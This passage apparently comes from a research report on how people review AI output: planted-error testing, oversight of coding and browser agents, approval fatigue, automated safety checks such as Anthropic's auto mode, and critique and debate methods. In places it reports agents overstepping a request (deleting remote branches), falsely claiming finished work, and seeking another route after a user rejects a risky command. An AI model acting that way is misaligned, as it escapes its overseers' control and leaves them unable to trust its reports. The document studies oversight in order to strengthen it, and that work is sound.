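The company then changed the guidelines, which had listed three kinds of suspicious behaviour to look for in the video: irregular typing patterns, unusual body movements and irregular eye movements. It dropped irregular typing, added the presence of an external resource, and told proctors not to uphold a signal if they saw nothing suspicious. According to ZenML, it also stressed that the signal was only a preliminary alert. In July 2025, about five months after the first test, Belzak and colleagues repeated the test with 170 other sessions. Proctors rejected 71% of the fake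 signals, although Duolingo had not retrained the model or changed the screen.

The most important change may have been to stop counting irregular typing as confirmation of the signal. The signal was already about typing, and a proctor who has just read that someone's typing is odd can probably find an odd pause in almost any recording. The new guidelines directed proctors to evidence that the model hadn't used.

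The new wording may not have caused the whole rise, because the two tests weren't a randomised comparison. The sessions were different, and other things may have changed between February and July.

The new guidelines may also have led proctors to miss more cheating, because they rejected 13% of the model's genuine signals, up from 9%. Belzak and colleagues describe a trade-off between false accusations and missed cheating, but they acknowledge that nobody knows which of those signals were correct. The increase could consist entirely of false alarms that proctors were right to reject. Suppose that 18% of the genuine signals were false alarms, and that proctors rejected these as often as the fake ones while upholding every correct signal. They would have rejected 9% of all genuine signals before the change and 13% after it, as Duolingo observed. To find out whether proctors missed more cheating,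 the company would also need to plant sessions with confirmed cheating, which Belzak and colleagues suggest for future work.

Results also differed by the test taker's nationality. The percentages below are estimates from a statistical model. The Western group consists of American, Canadian and French test takers.

| Test takers | Sessions, first and second test | Fake signals rejected, old guidelines | Fake signals rejected, new guidelines |
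|---|---|---|---|
| Western | 25, 30 | 68% | 87% |
| Chinese | 28, 17 | 18% | 71% |
| Indian | 15, 19 | 40% | 58% |

Under the old guidelines, proctors upheld most of the false accusations against Chinese test takers and about a third of those against Western ones, a statistically significant difference. Under the new guidelines, the gap between Chinese and Western test takers was no longer significant, but the gap between Indian and Western test takers was. The groups are too small for precise estimates, but reporting only the overall catch rate of 50% would have hidden a serious unfairness. An organisation that plants errors should therefore record whom each one would have harmed.

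The fake signals were probably easier to reject than the model's real false alarms. Belzak and colleagues attached the fake signals to ordinary sessions, which the model had scored at about −6 on average. If that score is in log-odds, it means a roughly 0.2% chance of copy-typing. Real false alarms come from honest people whose typing resembles copying, and some of them may also look more suspicious on video. If so, proctors were rejecting fewer than half of the real false alarms under the old guidelines.

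### Running such a programme

An organisation that plants errors in AI outputs first has to decide where to get them. The best source is the system's own past mistakes, caught later through a complaint or an audit, because they are as hard to spot as real errors. Invented ones are easier to produce but may be too obvious. To check, the organisation can show experienced reviewers a mixture of real and planted errors and ask which are which. If the reviewers do better than chance, the planted errors need more work. Riz à Porta and colleagues suggest a similar quality check for airports, in which staff combine weapons and bags in advance and inspect the result. This works only where screeners can't see the actual bag.

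The programme should choose the items at random and spread them over reviewers, shifts and types of case. If all the planted errors appear on quiet mornings, the organisation will learn little about how well reviewers catch errors on busy afternoons. The programme should also include outputs that experts have confirmed to be correct, so that the organisation can measure false rejections.

Planting errors more often produces a useful result sooner, but it takes more of the reviewer's time and makes errors seem more common than they are. At one planted error per 100 outputs, a reviewer who handles 200 outputs a day will see 40 planted errors in four working weeks. Even this rate can change the share of errors a reviewer catches. A reviewer with the first section's d′ of 1.8 who aims only to be right as often as possible catches about 2% of errors when 0.5% of outputs are wrong. Planting errors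 in another 1% of outputs raises the prevalence to 1.5% and the catch rate to about 8%. The measured rate therefore applies to a queue with planted errors in it, and if an organisation stops planting them after a month of measurement, its reviewers may go back to catching a smaller share of errors.

Feedback should come immediately after the decision, as it does at airports. Given what Caruso and colleagues found, it should cover the planted errors rather than every output. Duolingo gave its proctors no feedback because it wanted to see how they behaved when they suspected nothing. That makes sense for a first measurement, but staff in a permanent programme will find out about the planted errors anyway, and it seems fairer to tell them in advance that these exist without saying when they will appear. A drawback of immediate feedback is that reviewers may learn to recognise the style of the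 planted errors.

The system must remove planted errors whatever the reviewer decides. Otherwise, an error that someone approves could reach a patient's record, and the test would cause the harm it was meant to prevent. Duolingo avoided this by using sessions whose results were already final. For live work, the planted version should exist only on the reviewer's screen. An airport screener also needs to check the bag again without the fictional weapon, because the bag may contain a real one. The organisation should also keep planted items out of its training data. ZenML describes how reviewers' approvals of false signals can become training labels, which make the next model more confident in the same mistakes.

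### What 12 catches out of 40 show

Suppose that a reviewer catches 12 of 40 planted errors, or 30%. The true catch rate could be quite different, because luck plays a large part in so small a sample. A simple way to calculate a 95% interval is to add two catches and two misses before applying the usual formula:

p = (12 + 2) / (40 + 4) ≈ 0.318

0.318 ± 1.96 × √(0.318 × 0.682 / 44) ≈ 0.318 ± 0.138

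The interval runs from about 18% to 46%. This is precise enough to show that the reviewer misses more than half of the errors, but not to rank colleagues. A colleague who caught 20 of 40 would look much better, but the difference wouldn't be statistically significant. With 120 catches out of 400, the interval narrows to between 26% and 35%. A team of ten can collect 400 planted errors in a month if each person sees 40. The interval calculation treats the decisions as independent, so the true interval will be wider if some reviewers are much better than others.

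The catch rate also gives an estimate of how many real errors reviewers missed. Programmers use the same reasoning when they seed code with known defects. If reviewers caught six real errors in a month and their catch rate is 30%, there were probably about 20 real errors, and they missed 14. Using the ends of the interval gives a range of 7 to 27 missed errors, which would be wider if it allowed for chance in the six. The estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones, so it is too low if real errors are harder to catch.

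### Attention and the errors nobody planted

If one item in 100 is a planted error, reviewers spend about 1% of their time on planted errors instead of real work, plus the time it takes to read feedback. Most organisations could spare that time, but it is harder to justify in an emergency queue, where each delay matters. Reviewers might also be slower to report a strange output if they suspect it is a test, which is another reason to reveal planted errors immediately.

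A more serious problem is that planted targets direct attention to particular kinds of error. In another of Becker and colleagues' experiments, students looked for either a T or an O. When all the planted targets were of one kind, students got better at finding that kind in the ordinary displays but no better at finding the other. A further experiment, which tracked the eye movements of 32 students, suggested why. Students looked first at the items that resembled the kind of target they had seen most often, and they didn't inspect more items when there were planted targets.

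People who search for many different things at once also tend to miss the rare ones. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players searched for 78 illegal items. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, a reviewer who often sees planted arithmetic mistakes may become very good at catching them and still approve a report that cites a nonexistent source.

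Wolfe's bursts helped even though the guns and knives in them weren't the same ones that people then had to find. Becker and colleagues think that varied examples might even improve detection of a whole category, such as weapons, but nobody has shown this yet. They doubt that airports could plant every kind of threat often enough.

An organisation can at least measure how well reviewers catch unfamiliar errors by holding some kinds back. It could plant a new kind every few weeks without warning and record how many reviewers catch it the first time they see it. If reviewers catch 70% of the familiar kinds and 30% of the new ones, 30% is the better guide to how often they will catch a mistake that nobody anticipated.

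## People reviewing the work of software agents

A software agent uses a language model to do a task in many steps, such as editing files, running commands or clicking through websites. Its reviewer has to judge the steps as well as the finished work, because a step can do damage that doesn't show in the result. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on the same code. The agent issued a command to delete branches on a remote server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

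### What each display can reveal

The reviewer of an agent may see up to six displays.

| Display | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | A misunderstanding of the task, before any work starts | Whether the agent will follow the plan |
| Log of steps | A bad source, a guess or a skipped step | Better options that the agent never considered |
| Request for approval | A dangerous action, before it happens | Often, what the action will do |
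| Code change | Every line the agent added or removed | Actions outside the code, such as leaking a password |
| Test results | Failures in the cases that the tests cover | Failures in all other cases |
| Summary | What the agent reports having done | Whether the report is true |

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers rarely looked at the log while an agent worked, and when they did, they only glanced at it. When they reviewed the result, they tended to treat the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done, and passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. But an agent can depart from its plan, and incorrect code can pass its tests. The developers partly made up for this by giving agents small tasks with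 results that were easy to check.

Reviewers can't safely rely on an agent's summary of its own work either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 41% said agents often claimed to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken. Only 20% said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

### Silent defects that pass the checks

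Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured how often programmers catch an agent's mistakes when the usual signs look good. Thirty-six people with at least basic knowledge of Python each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent wrote correct code, and in two it wrote code that passed the supplied automatic checks but had a silent defect. In the other two, the checks failed and a comment explained the problem.

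Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They had to get the checks to pass before moving on, but the researchers had told them the checks covered only basic functions.

Reviewers fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 defects they missed (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher for the defects they fixed. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor reason to skip a second check.

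People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The ratings averaged 4.1 out of 5 on tasks where people fixed the defect and 3.5 on tasks where they missed it. But they were useful only for comparing one person's tasks with each other, because people who generally rated themselves as thorough did not check more than people who rated themselves lower.

Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into repairing the code, so the gap doesn't prove that slower reviewers catch more defects.

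In one task, the agent had to add up a gym member's charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges, but its code ignored refunds too. For a member with an approved charge of $50 and a refund of $50, the code returned $50 instead of $0. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge, which the code handled correctly, wouldn't necessarily expose the error. To catch it, the participant had to test a charge together with a refund and notice that the total was wrong, or find the mistake by reading the code.

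Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far the checking got in each case. Their counts show where the 43 misses occurred, across all six tasks:

| Where the checking stopped | Misses |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Checked only in general ways, such as asking the agent to "check" the code | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
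| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

Nearly everyone did some checking of their own, so urging them to check would not have addressed the problem. In 29 of the 43 misses, they never examined a risk specific to the task. They fixed the defect in 26 of the 35 cases where they produced evidence of it. An interface that suggested a test that could reveal the defect, or showed which requirements were untested, would address the most common failure, though the researchers did not try one.

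The refund defect was the easiest to catch, and 9 of 12 people fixed it. Only 1 of 12 fixed a defect in a timetable program, which treated two classes as overlapping if one started exactly when the other ended. The only error in the code was a "<=" that should have been "<". Average confidence on that task was still 4.1.

Halfway through, participants saw the results for their first three solutions. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely than before to do extra checks, but their checks were better targeted and they interpreted the results better. Their confidence barely changed. Practice with the tasks may explain some of the improvement, but the improvement is consistent with the case for giving reviewers feedback on planted errors.

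A visible failure may also make people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9%) when one task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and one more fix would have doubled it. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.046) and remained so after adjustment for task difficulty. However, people fixed about 40% of silent defects whether these came before or after the visible failure, so the evidence that failures improve later checking is weak.

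The overall catch rate might be lower at work, because two-thirds of the agent's solutions in this study contained a defect and people miss more errors when errors are rare. But some participants said they would have checked more carefully if the code had mattered. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. People who often used agents did no better or worse than people who seldom did.

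### Showing requirements and assumptions

If people don't know what to check, an interface could list it for them. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. They ran three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once using the standard display, a long log of steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent had failed to find the youth price and made an estimate. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. In another task, the participant believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to a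 shopping cart, although the cart in the browser contained two.

The second study compared three shorter displays of finished work: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written answer with links to supporting screenshots, and a specification. The specification listed the agent's assumptions and the task's requirements, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. People recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked answer and 65% with the specification. Each display had its own tasks, so the flowchart's tasks may have been harder. But people who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable, and a flowchart makes the process look tidy while hiding mistakes within a step.

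In the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full log and linked each requirement to the relevant step and screenshot. Each participant judged four answers with this display and four with the standard one. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Time taken when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
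| Confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The detailed results imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, so the small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer rejections of right answers. The time saved and the size of the rise in confidence are uncertain in so small a study. Still, higher confidence among people who missed an error is a worrying side effect, because a confident reviewer has less reason to ask for help.

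The ticks may have caused some of that confidence. The researchers wrote the requirements and annotations by hand but based them on the agent's account. If the agent wrongly reported in its log that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick. The list showed people what to check, but the ticks gave them a reason not to check it. A designer could keep the requirements and assumptions but leave each box empty until the reviewer, or a test that doesn't depend on the agent's account, has confirmed that item.

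### Approval fatigue

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. After enough of these requests, people stop paying close attention to what they are approving, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. The company reported an approval rate of 93% for Claude Code, and later reported 97%.

The test in which paid testers caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands is better evidence of fatigue than these rates. According to Anthropic, the testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but testers who clicked through quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, which would lower the later rate.

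*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that software practitioners clicked through familiar permission prompts and sometimes skipped the review under time pressure. Software that treats repeated approvals as a sign of trust may therefore give an agent more freedom because its user is tired. Users also turn prompts off. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

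*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that some approval prompts show a command but not its effect on the user's files, so even an attentive reader can't tell what the command will do. Its example is "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. Failures of user review contributed to the incidents in 105 of the study's 290 reports. In 80 the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative.

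Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily take the same care when it asks them to approve an action. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one kind of action without a close look, compared with 67% of other developers. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved without a close look, compared with 43% of those who didn't. This difference remained after an adjustment for how much and how long developers had used agents, which may affect both how many problems they hear of and how much they approve. All these figures are self-reported, and people who know the risks may be more honest about their habits.

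In response, Anthropic replaced most prompts with an automated check called auto mode, which blocks actions that look dangerous or go beyond the user's request. Auto mode caught 89% of the 1,053 commands planted in the test, including 137 that the testers also caught and 800 that they missed. As with mammograms, people were little help where the software failed. The testers caught only 6 commands that auto mode missed, so adding their decisions would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

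The comparison probably favors the software somewhat, because the testers had no work of their own at stake. The automated check also did worse on real cases. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the check would block about five in every 1,000, and only one of those blocks would be right. A person who had to review all five might soon stop reading them. In auto mode, the agent usually responds to a wrong block by trying another approach, so false alarms take little of the user's attention. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

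### Approving steps, plans or results

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products that ask for approval at certain points instead of at every step. The coding agent Devin, for example, asks the user to approve its plan and later the finished code change.

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts, which suggests that people read plans more carefully. The difference is hard to interpret, though, because users may reject a sound plan when they prefer another approach. Nobody planted errors in the plans, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch errors.

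The best kind of approval depends on the error. In the branch example, a plan to "delete old branches" would have looked fine because it repeated the user's request. A prompt showing the command could have stopped the deletion if the user had read it and noticed the word "remote". A review of the finished code would have come too late and shown nothing wrong. With the refund defect, the plan could have included "subtract refunds" and no single step was dangerous, so only the code or a good test would have exposed the mistake.

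A sensible arrangement would therefore have the user approve the plan, the agent stop only before actions that are hard to undo, and both tests and a person check the result. Developers seem to want something similar. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted them to pause when instructions were ambiguous. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts could show whether an action is recoverable, so that users know which actions to check carefully.

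The same study notes that agents are designed to look for another way to reach the goal when a user rejects an action. A user who turns down one risky command may soon see a different command with the same effect. The screen could help by showing the earlier refusal next to the new request.

### Selecting the code that needs attention

A finished change can be hundreds of lines long, and 69% of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with agents. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 25% of developers used AI to prioritise among changes to review, and 13% used it to prioritise among pull requests, which are sets of changes proposed for the shared code.

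*From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ambitious system, ARCTIC, which Meta introduced gradually in spring 2026. ARCTIC uses the developer's conversation with the agent and related documents to infer what the developer wanted. It also writes a plain-language description of the change, based on the code rather than the agent's summary. It compares this description with the inferred intent and gives a "drift" score from 0 for a perfect match to 100 for a complete mismatch. A separate feature, Spotlight, lists the few parts of the code that most need a person's attention.

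The researchers compared successive versions of 193 code changes. The drift score fell by 5.8 points more when authors saw it than when they didn't, but the result was only borderline significant. Authors chose whether to use the screen that showed the score, so those who did may have been more careful anyway. The study also used the same score to measure success, and authors who see a score may revise their code until the score improves, even if the code doesn't get better.

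Spotlight's selections are better than those of Meta's earlier AI reviewer but still miss most problems. In a test on 208 changes with known problems, its top five findings included the right location for only 10% of the changes. It was better at detecting whether a change needed any comment. It flagged 58% of the changes with problems, and the overall results imply that it also flagged about 38% of the clean ones. If one change in ten has a problem, a change that Spotlight leaves unflagged has about a 7% chance of having one.

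If drift is low and Spotlight flags nothing, Meta lets the author declare the change correct and add it to the shared code without a colleague reviewing it first. Meta has traced no defects to these changes so far, but developers have undone 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of ordinary changes. The numbers may be too small to mean much, since only 78 authors a week were completing the process in late spring. A better test would be to plant defects in unflagged code and see whether authors find them.

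### Why few reverts don't mean few errors

Companies often judge their reviews by how many changes they later have to revert. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI. By April 2026, ten months later, pull requests per developer had roughly doubled, and the share that were reverts had declined slightly.

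The number of pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84%.

This could mean that the human reviews had been doing little good, or that AI reviews replaced them well. Reverts aren't enough to tell, because developers revert a change only after someone notices a fault in it. A security hole may go unnoticed for years, and code that is hard to maintain may never cause a revert. Developers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. He and colleagues looked for such repairs and found no increase, but they could see only whether the same author soon opened a bug fix in the same collection of code, not whether it touched the same files.

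A made-up example shows how little the revert rate may change when reviewers catch fewer defects. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 proposed changes are defective, and that developers eventually revert one in 15 of the defective changes that get through. If reviewers catch 20, the other 30 lead to two reverts, or about 0.20% of the 980 accepted changes. If reviewers catch only 10, the other 40 lead to between two and three reverts, or about 0.27% of 990. Halving the catch rate therefore raises the revert rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A small change in how quickly people notice faults could hide that entire increase.

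He and colleagues interpret their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not as proof that quality held up, which seems right. Human attention has also declined outside this company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations working on AI. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per line on AI-assisted changes as on all changes in early 2024. For changes without detectable AI use, the figure was 46%, so AI-written code can't be the only cause. Fewer comments could also mean cleaner code, but a team would need to plant defects to find out.

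### Whether to keep people in the loop

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing an agent wears down the abilities that oversight requires. They extend Lisanne Bainbridge's point that operators lose skills by watching automation. People who spend the day approving an agent's work get less practice at doing it themselves, so they become worse at judging it and approve more. Developers may then use those approvals to train the next model. If tired reviewers approve confident summaries and simple plans, training could favour outputs that are easy to approve over ones that are easy to check.

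Each link in this chain is plausible, but the evidence is uneven. Approval fatigue and overreliance are well documented. The feedback through training is a prediction, which Mitchell and colleagues call "potential". In the study of silent defects, frequent users of agents did no worse, which gives little support to the claim that using agents erodes skill. But the study compared only 36 people at one point in time, so it could easily have missed a gradual decline.

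Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a long plan, which is harder to follow. They also doubt that better explanations will be enough, because a tired person won't read them. They therefore propose changing the job as well as the interface. People would record their own view before seeing the agent's, review related actions in one batch, take breaks, regularly work without AI, and be tested with planted errors. Organisations would remove productivity targets that reward quick approval. These proposals draw on earlier research, but the paper doesn't test them on agents.

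*The End of Code Review* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from much the same problem. If people approve agent-written code because it looks right and passes its tests, their approval adds little. The paper proposes having independent agents check the code, with people stepping in only when those agents are uncertain or a change is risky enough. The strongest evidence for this is the 89% that Anthropic's automated check caught. But a dangerous command can often be recognised from the command itself and the user's request, whereas a missing refund is wrong only because of one requirement of the task. The proposal's weakness is that people would never see an error that the checking agent confidently missed.

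Ordinary tests are better suited than people to some of the reviewer's work. Once someone has written a test with a $50 charge and a $50 refund, it will catch that defect in every future version of the code, even when reviewers are tired. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) suggests that a high-risk change may need several independent checks, including automated analysis of the code, tests written by people as well as by AI, and a trial release to a small share of users. The trial release can expose faults that nobody thought to test for.

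Deciding which tests to write is difficult. Some participants in the study of silent defects asked the agent to write them, but an agent that has misunderstood a requirement may write a test with the same misunderstanding. People don't automatically think of the right test either, and 29 of the misses involved no task-specific check. Reviewers would probably do better if they wrote at least one test for each requirement before the agent starts, when they are looking at the request and not at a plausible solution. They would then have written a test for the instruction to subtract refunds. The timetable defect would have been harder to prevent, because someone would still have had to think of two classes that meet at exactly the same minute.

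## Critiques, debates and formal proofs as aids for judging difficult work

AI models now produce a lot of mathematics, code and science for which most reviewers don't know the right answer and couldn't work it out. Reviewers can't test this work the way a programmer tests a refund, by checking the result against a total they already know. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Its models had spent an average of three hours on each result, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). A mathematician who checked one paper a week would need almost 14 years to finish, and few mathematicians know enough of the fields involved to try.

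Researchers have tried to help such reviewers by having a model write a critique that points out possible errors, or by having two models argue for opposite answers. In some fields, a model can also write its answer in a form that a computer can check. Researchers hope each method will let a person judge a specific claim, such as "this line uses the wrong base", even if that person couldn't produce the whole answer.

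### Critiques written by models

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to write critiques pointing out flaws in summaries. For example, when a summary set a story in a medieval kingdom, the model wrote that the kingdom was in a video game. Paid reviewers then looked for flaws in summaries of long passages, either unaided or with eight of the model's critiques on screen. Some summaries contained a hard-to-detect flaw that their writers had included deliberately.

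With the critiques, reviewers found the planted flaw in 45% of the misleading summaries, compared with 27% without them. The writers of those summaries also judged whether each criticism the reviewers made was valid. The valid share hardly changed, at 71% with the critiques and 73% without. But the averages imply that reviewers made more criticisms of both kinds when they had the critiques, with valid ones rising from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary and invalid ones from about 0.23 to 0.39.

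OpenAI later applied the idea to code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors had access to a model critic and were supposed to keep only bugs that it missed in at least one of three attempts. The researchers used these bugs to train a critic called CriticGPT and held some back to test it.

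Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in Python, reviewed the test code without help and took about 50 minutes per item. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did. When the code contained a naturally occurring error that a person had already caught, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one 63% of the time.

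The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist, and raised trivial complaints, much more often than people did. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this by generating many candidate comments and choosing the critique with the highest value of

quality score + λ × number of comments

where the quality score comes from a model trained on human ratings. A higher λ produces longer critiques, which catch more real bugs and contain more false ones. Changing λ therefore shifts the critic's threshold without raising its sensitivity.

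Adding a person improved the trade-off between completeness and false bugs. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete critiques than contractors working alone, and included fewer false bugs than CriticGPT did. But their critiques were no more complete than CriticGPT's own. The contractors often deleted the model's comments and less often added their own, so they contributed mainly by removing false criticisms. Radiologists were similarly better at dismissing false marks than at finding unmarked cancers.

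CriticGPT also examined answers, most of them not code, that one contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second contractor who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second contractors gave such low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison slightly overstates how much the critiques helped people judge the answers, because CriticGPT had picked out the suspicious ones first. Some contractors may also have agreed with a false criticism. Still, a critic with this success rate is useful for deciding which approved work to check again.

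### Errors that the critic doesn't mention

A critique could steer a reviewer's attention the way marks on a mammogram do, so that people miss more of the errors it leaves out. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, ran an experiment that comes close to testing this. They planted 48 issues in 12 short programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers. A third of the reviews were done without an earlier review to work from, a third started from a review by GPT-4, and a third started from a review that listed every planted issue. The researchers presented this last review as automatically generated.

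GPT-4's reviews mentioned 42% of the planted issues on average. Developers who started from those reviews mentioned a median of 50% in their final reviews, the same as developers without help. The aided developers commented on 371 different lines in total, compared with 484 for the unaided developers, and mostly stayed near the places GPT-4 had flagged. In one program, GPT-4 missed a serious bug that converted numbers to base 8 when the user had asked for base 16.

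Tufano and colleagues count all the planted issues together, but a rough calculation can separate the ones GPT-4 left out. Of every 100 planted issues, GPT-4 mentioned 42, and the aided and unaided developers both found 50. If the aided developers kept all 42, they found only 8 of the other 58, or 14%. The unaided developers found more than 8 of those 58, unless they found all 42 that GPT-4 mentioned. If they found 30 of the 42, for example, they found 20 of the 58, or 34%.

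The calculation mixes an average with medians, and each group produced only 24 reviews, so the true fall could be much smaller or larger. Developers who started from GPT-4's review still looked for problems themselves, adding nearly five issues on average, though few of these were planted ones. Most of the additional issues in the GPT-4 group's reviews were low-severity.

The summary experiment provides similar, tentative evidence. Reviewers with help finished with about 50% more critiques than unaided reviewers. But they used about as many of the model's critiques as unaided reviewers wrote in total, so they wrote only about half as many themselves. This may have been harmless, since the model could have covered what they would have written.

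A better test would remove one correct comment from a critique, give the edited critique to one group of reviewers and no critique to another, and compare how often each group found the error that the comment had identified. Because both groups would be tested on the same error in the same work, a difference between them couldn't arise merely because critics miss the errors that people also find hard. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 50% to 30%, the researchers would need about 93 reviewers in each group, each tested on one such error. None of the critique experiments described here did this.

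Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after the developer has submitted their own comments. This is the search-first design from mammography, and it has the same drawback. Developers with an AI review saved no time in this experiment, even when the review listed every planted issue, because they had to read each comment and check it against the code. Writing a full review first would presumably take even longer. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a Swedish company's trial of two other arrangements, an AI that leads the review and an assistant that developers question during it. The assistant leaves developers free to decide where to look, but they don't ask about lines that seem fine to them.

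More capable critics will leave fewer errors unmentioned, but a lack of criticism may never be good evidence that the work is sound. Saunders and colleagues found that their models were better at telling good answers from bad ones than at explaining what was wrong, and the gap showed no clear sign of closing in larger models. A model may therefore detect that an answer is bad without producing a criticism that a person can use. An interface could show the model's criticisms alongside its estimate of how likely the answer is to contain a flaw. A reviewer who saw a high estimate and no criticisms would at least have a reason to keep looking.

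### Debates before a less informed judge

In a debate, a second model has a reason to mention whatever the first leaves out. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Khan and colleagues, tested debate on questions about short stories. Two models that could read the story each defended a different answer over several rounds, and a judge who couldn't read it picked one. The debaters could quote the story, and software checked the quotations. The researchers also swapped the order of the answers, in case judges favoured whichever came first. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time with neither the story nor a debate. For model judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

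These judges lacked access to the evidence, and a verified quotation gave them some of it. A reviewer of difficult code usually has all the evidence on screen but lacks the skill to interpret it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises several experiments in which this difference mattered. When the judge could see the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. It helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at recognising right answers.

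Carro and colleagues then tested 507 people who lacked knowledge of the subject matter. Participants judged claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as whether US policy in the 1970s had limited an existing market for supersonic aircraft. About half started with a false belief about the general topic. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each had three turns of up to 100 words. In a comparison condition, a single copy argued for an answer the researchers had assigned it, right or wrong, and the participant could ask it questions.

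| What participants saw | Right answers before | Right answers after |
|---|---|---|
| One model arguing for an assigned answer | 51% | 49% |
| Debate | 41% | 58% |
| Debate, followed by a majority vote of several judges | 43% | 63% |
| Debate, followed by a vote weighted by confidence | 46% | 65% |

All three gains after debates were statistically significant. But guessing between two answers gives 50% accuracy. Based on the percentages, about 92 people judged debates individually, and for a group of that size 58% isn't significantly better than guessing. Debate clearly moved people away from their false beliefs, but it is less clear that it enabled a single judge to recognise the truth.

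Voting looks more promising, and it takes little effort to arrange if the reviewers are available. Having the judges discuss the debate afterwards did not improve their accuracy (63% were right before the discussion and 62% after it). Confidence was a useful guide here, unlike in the study of silent code defects. People were at least 85% confident in 28% of their judgments, and three-quarters of those judgments were right.

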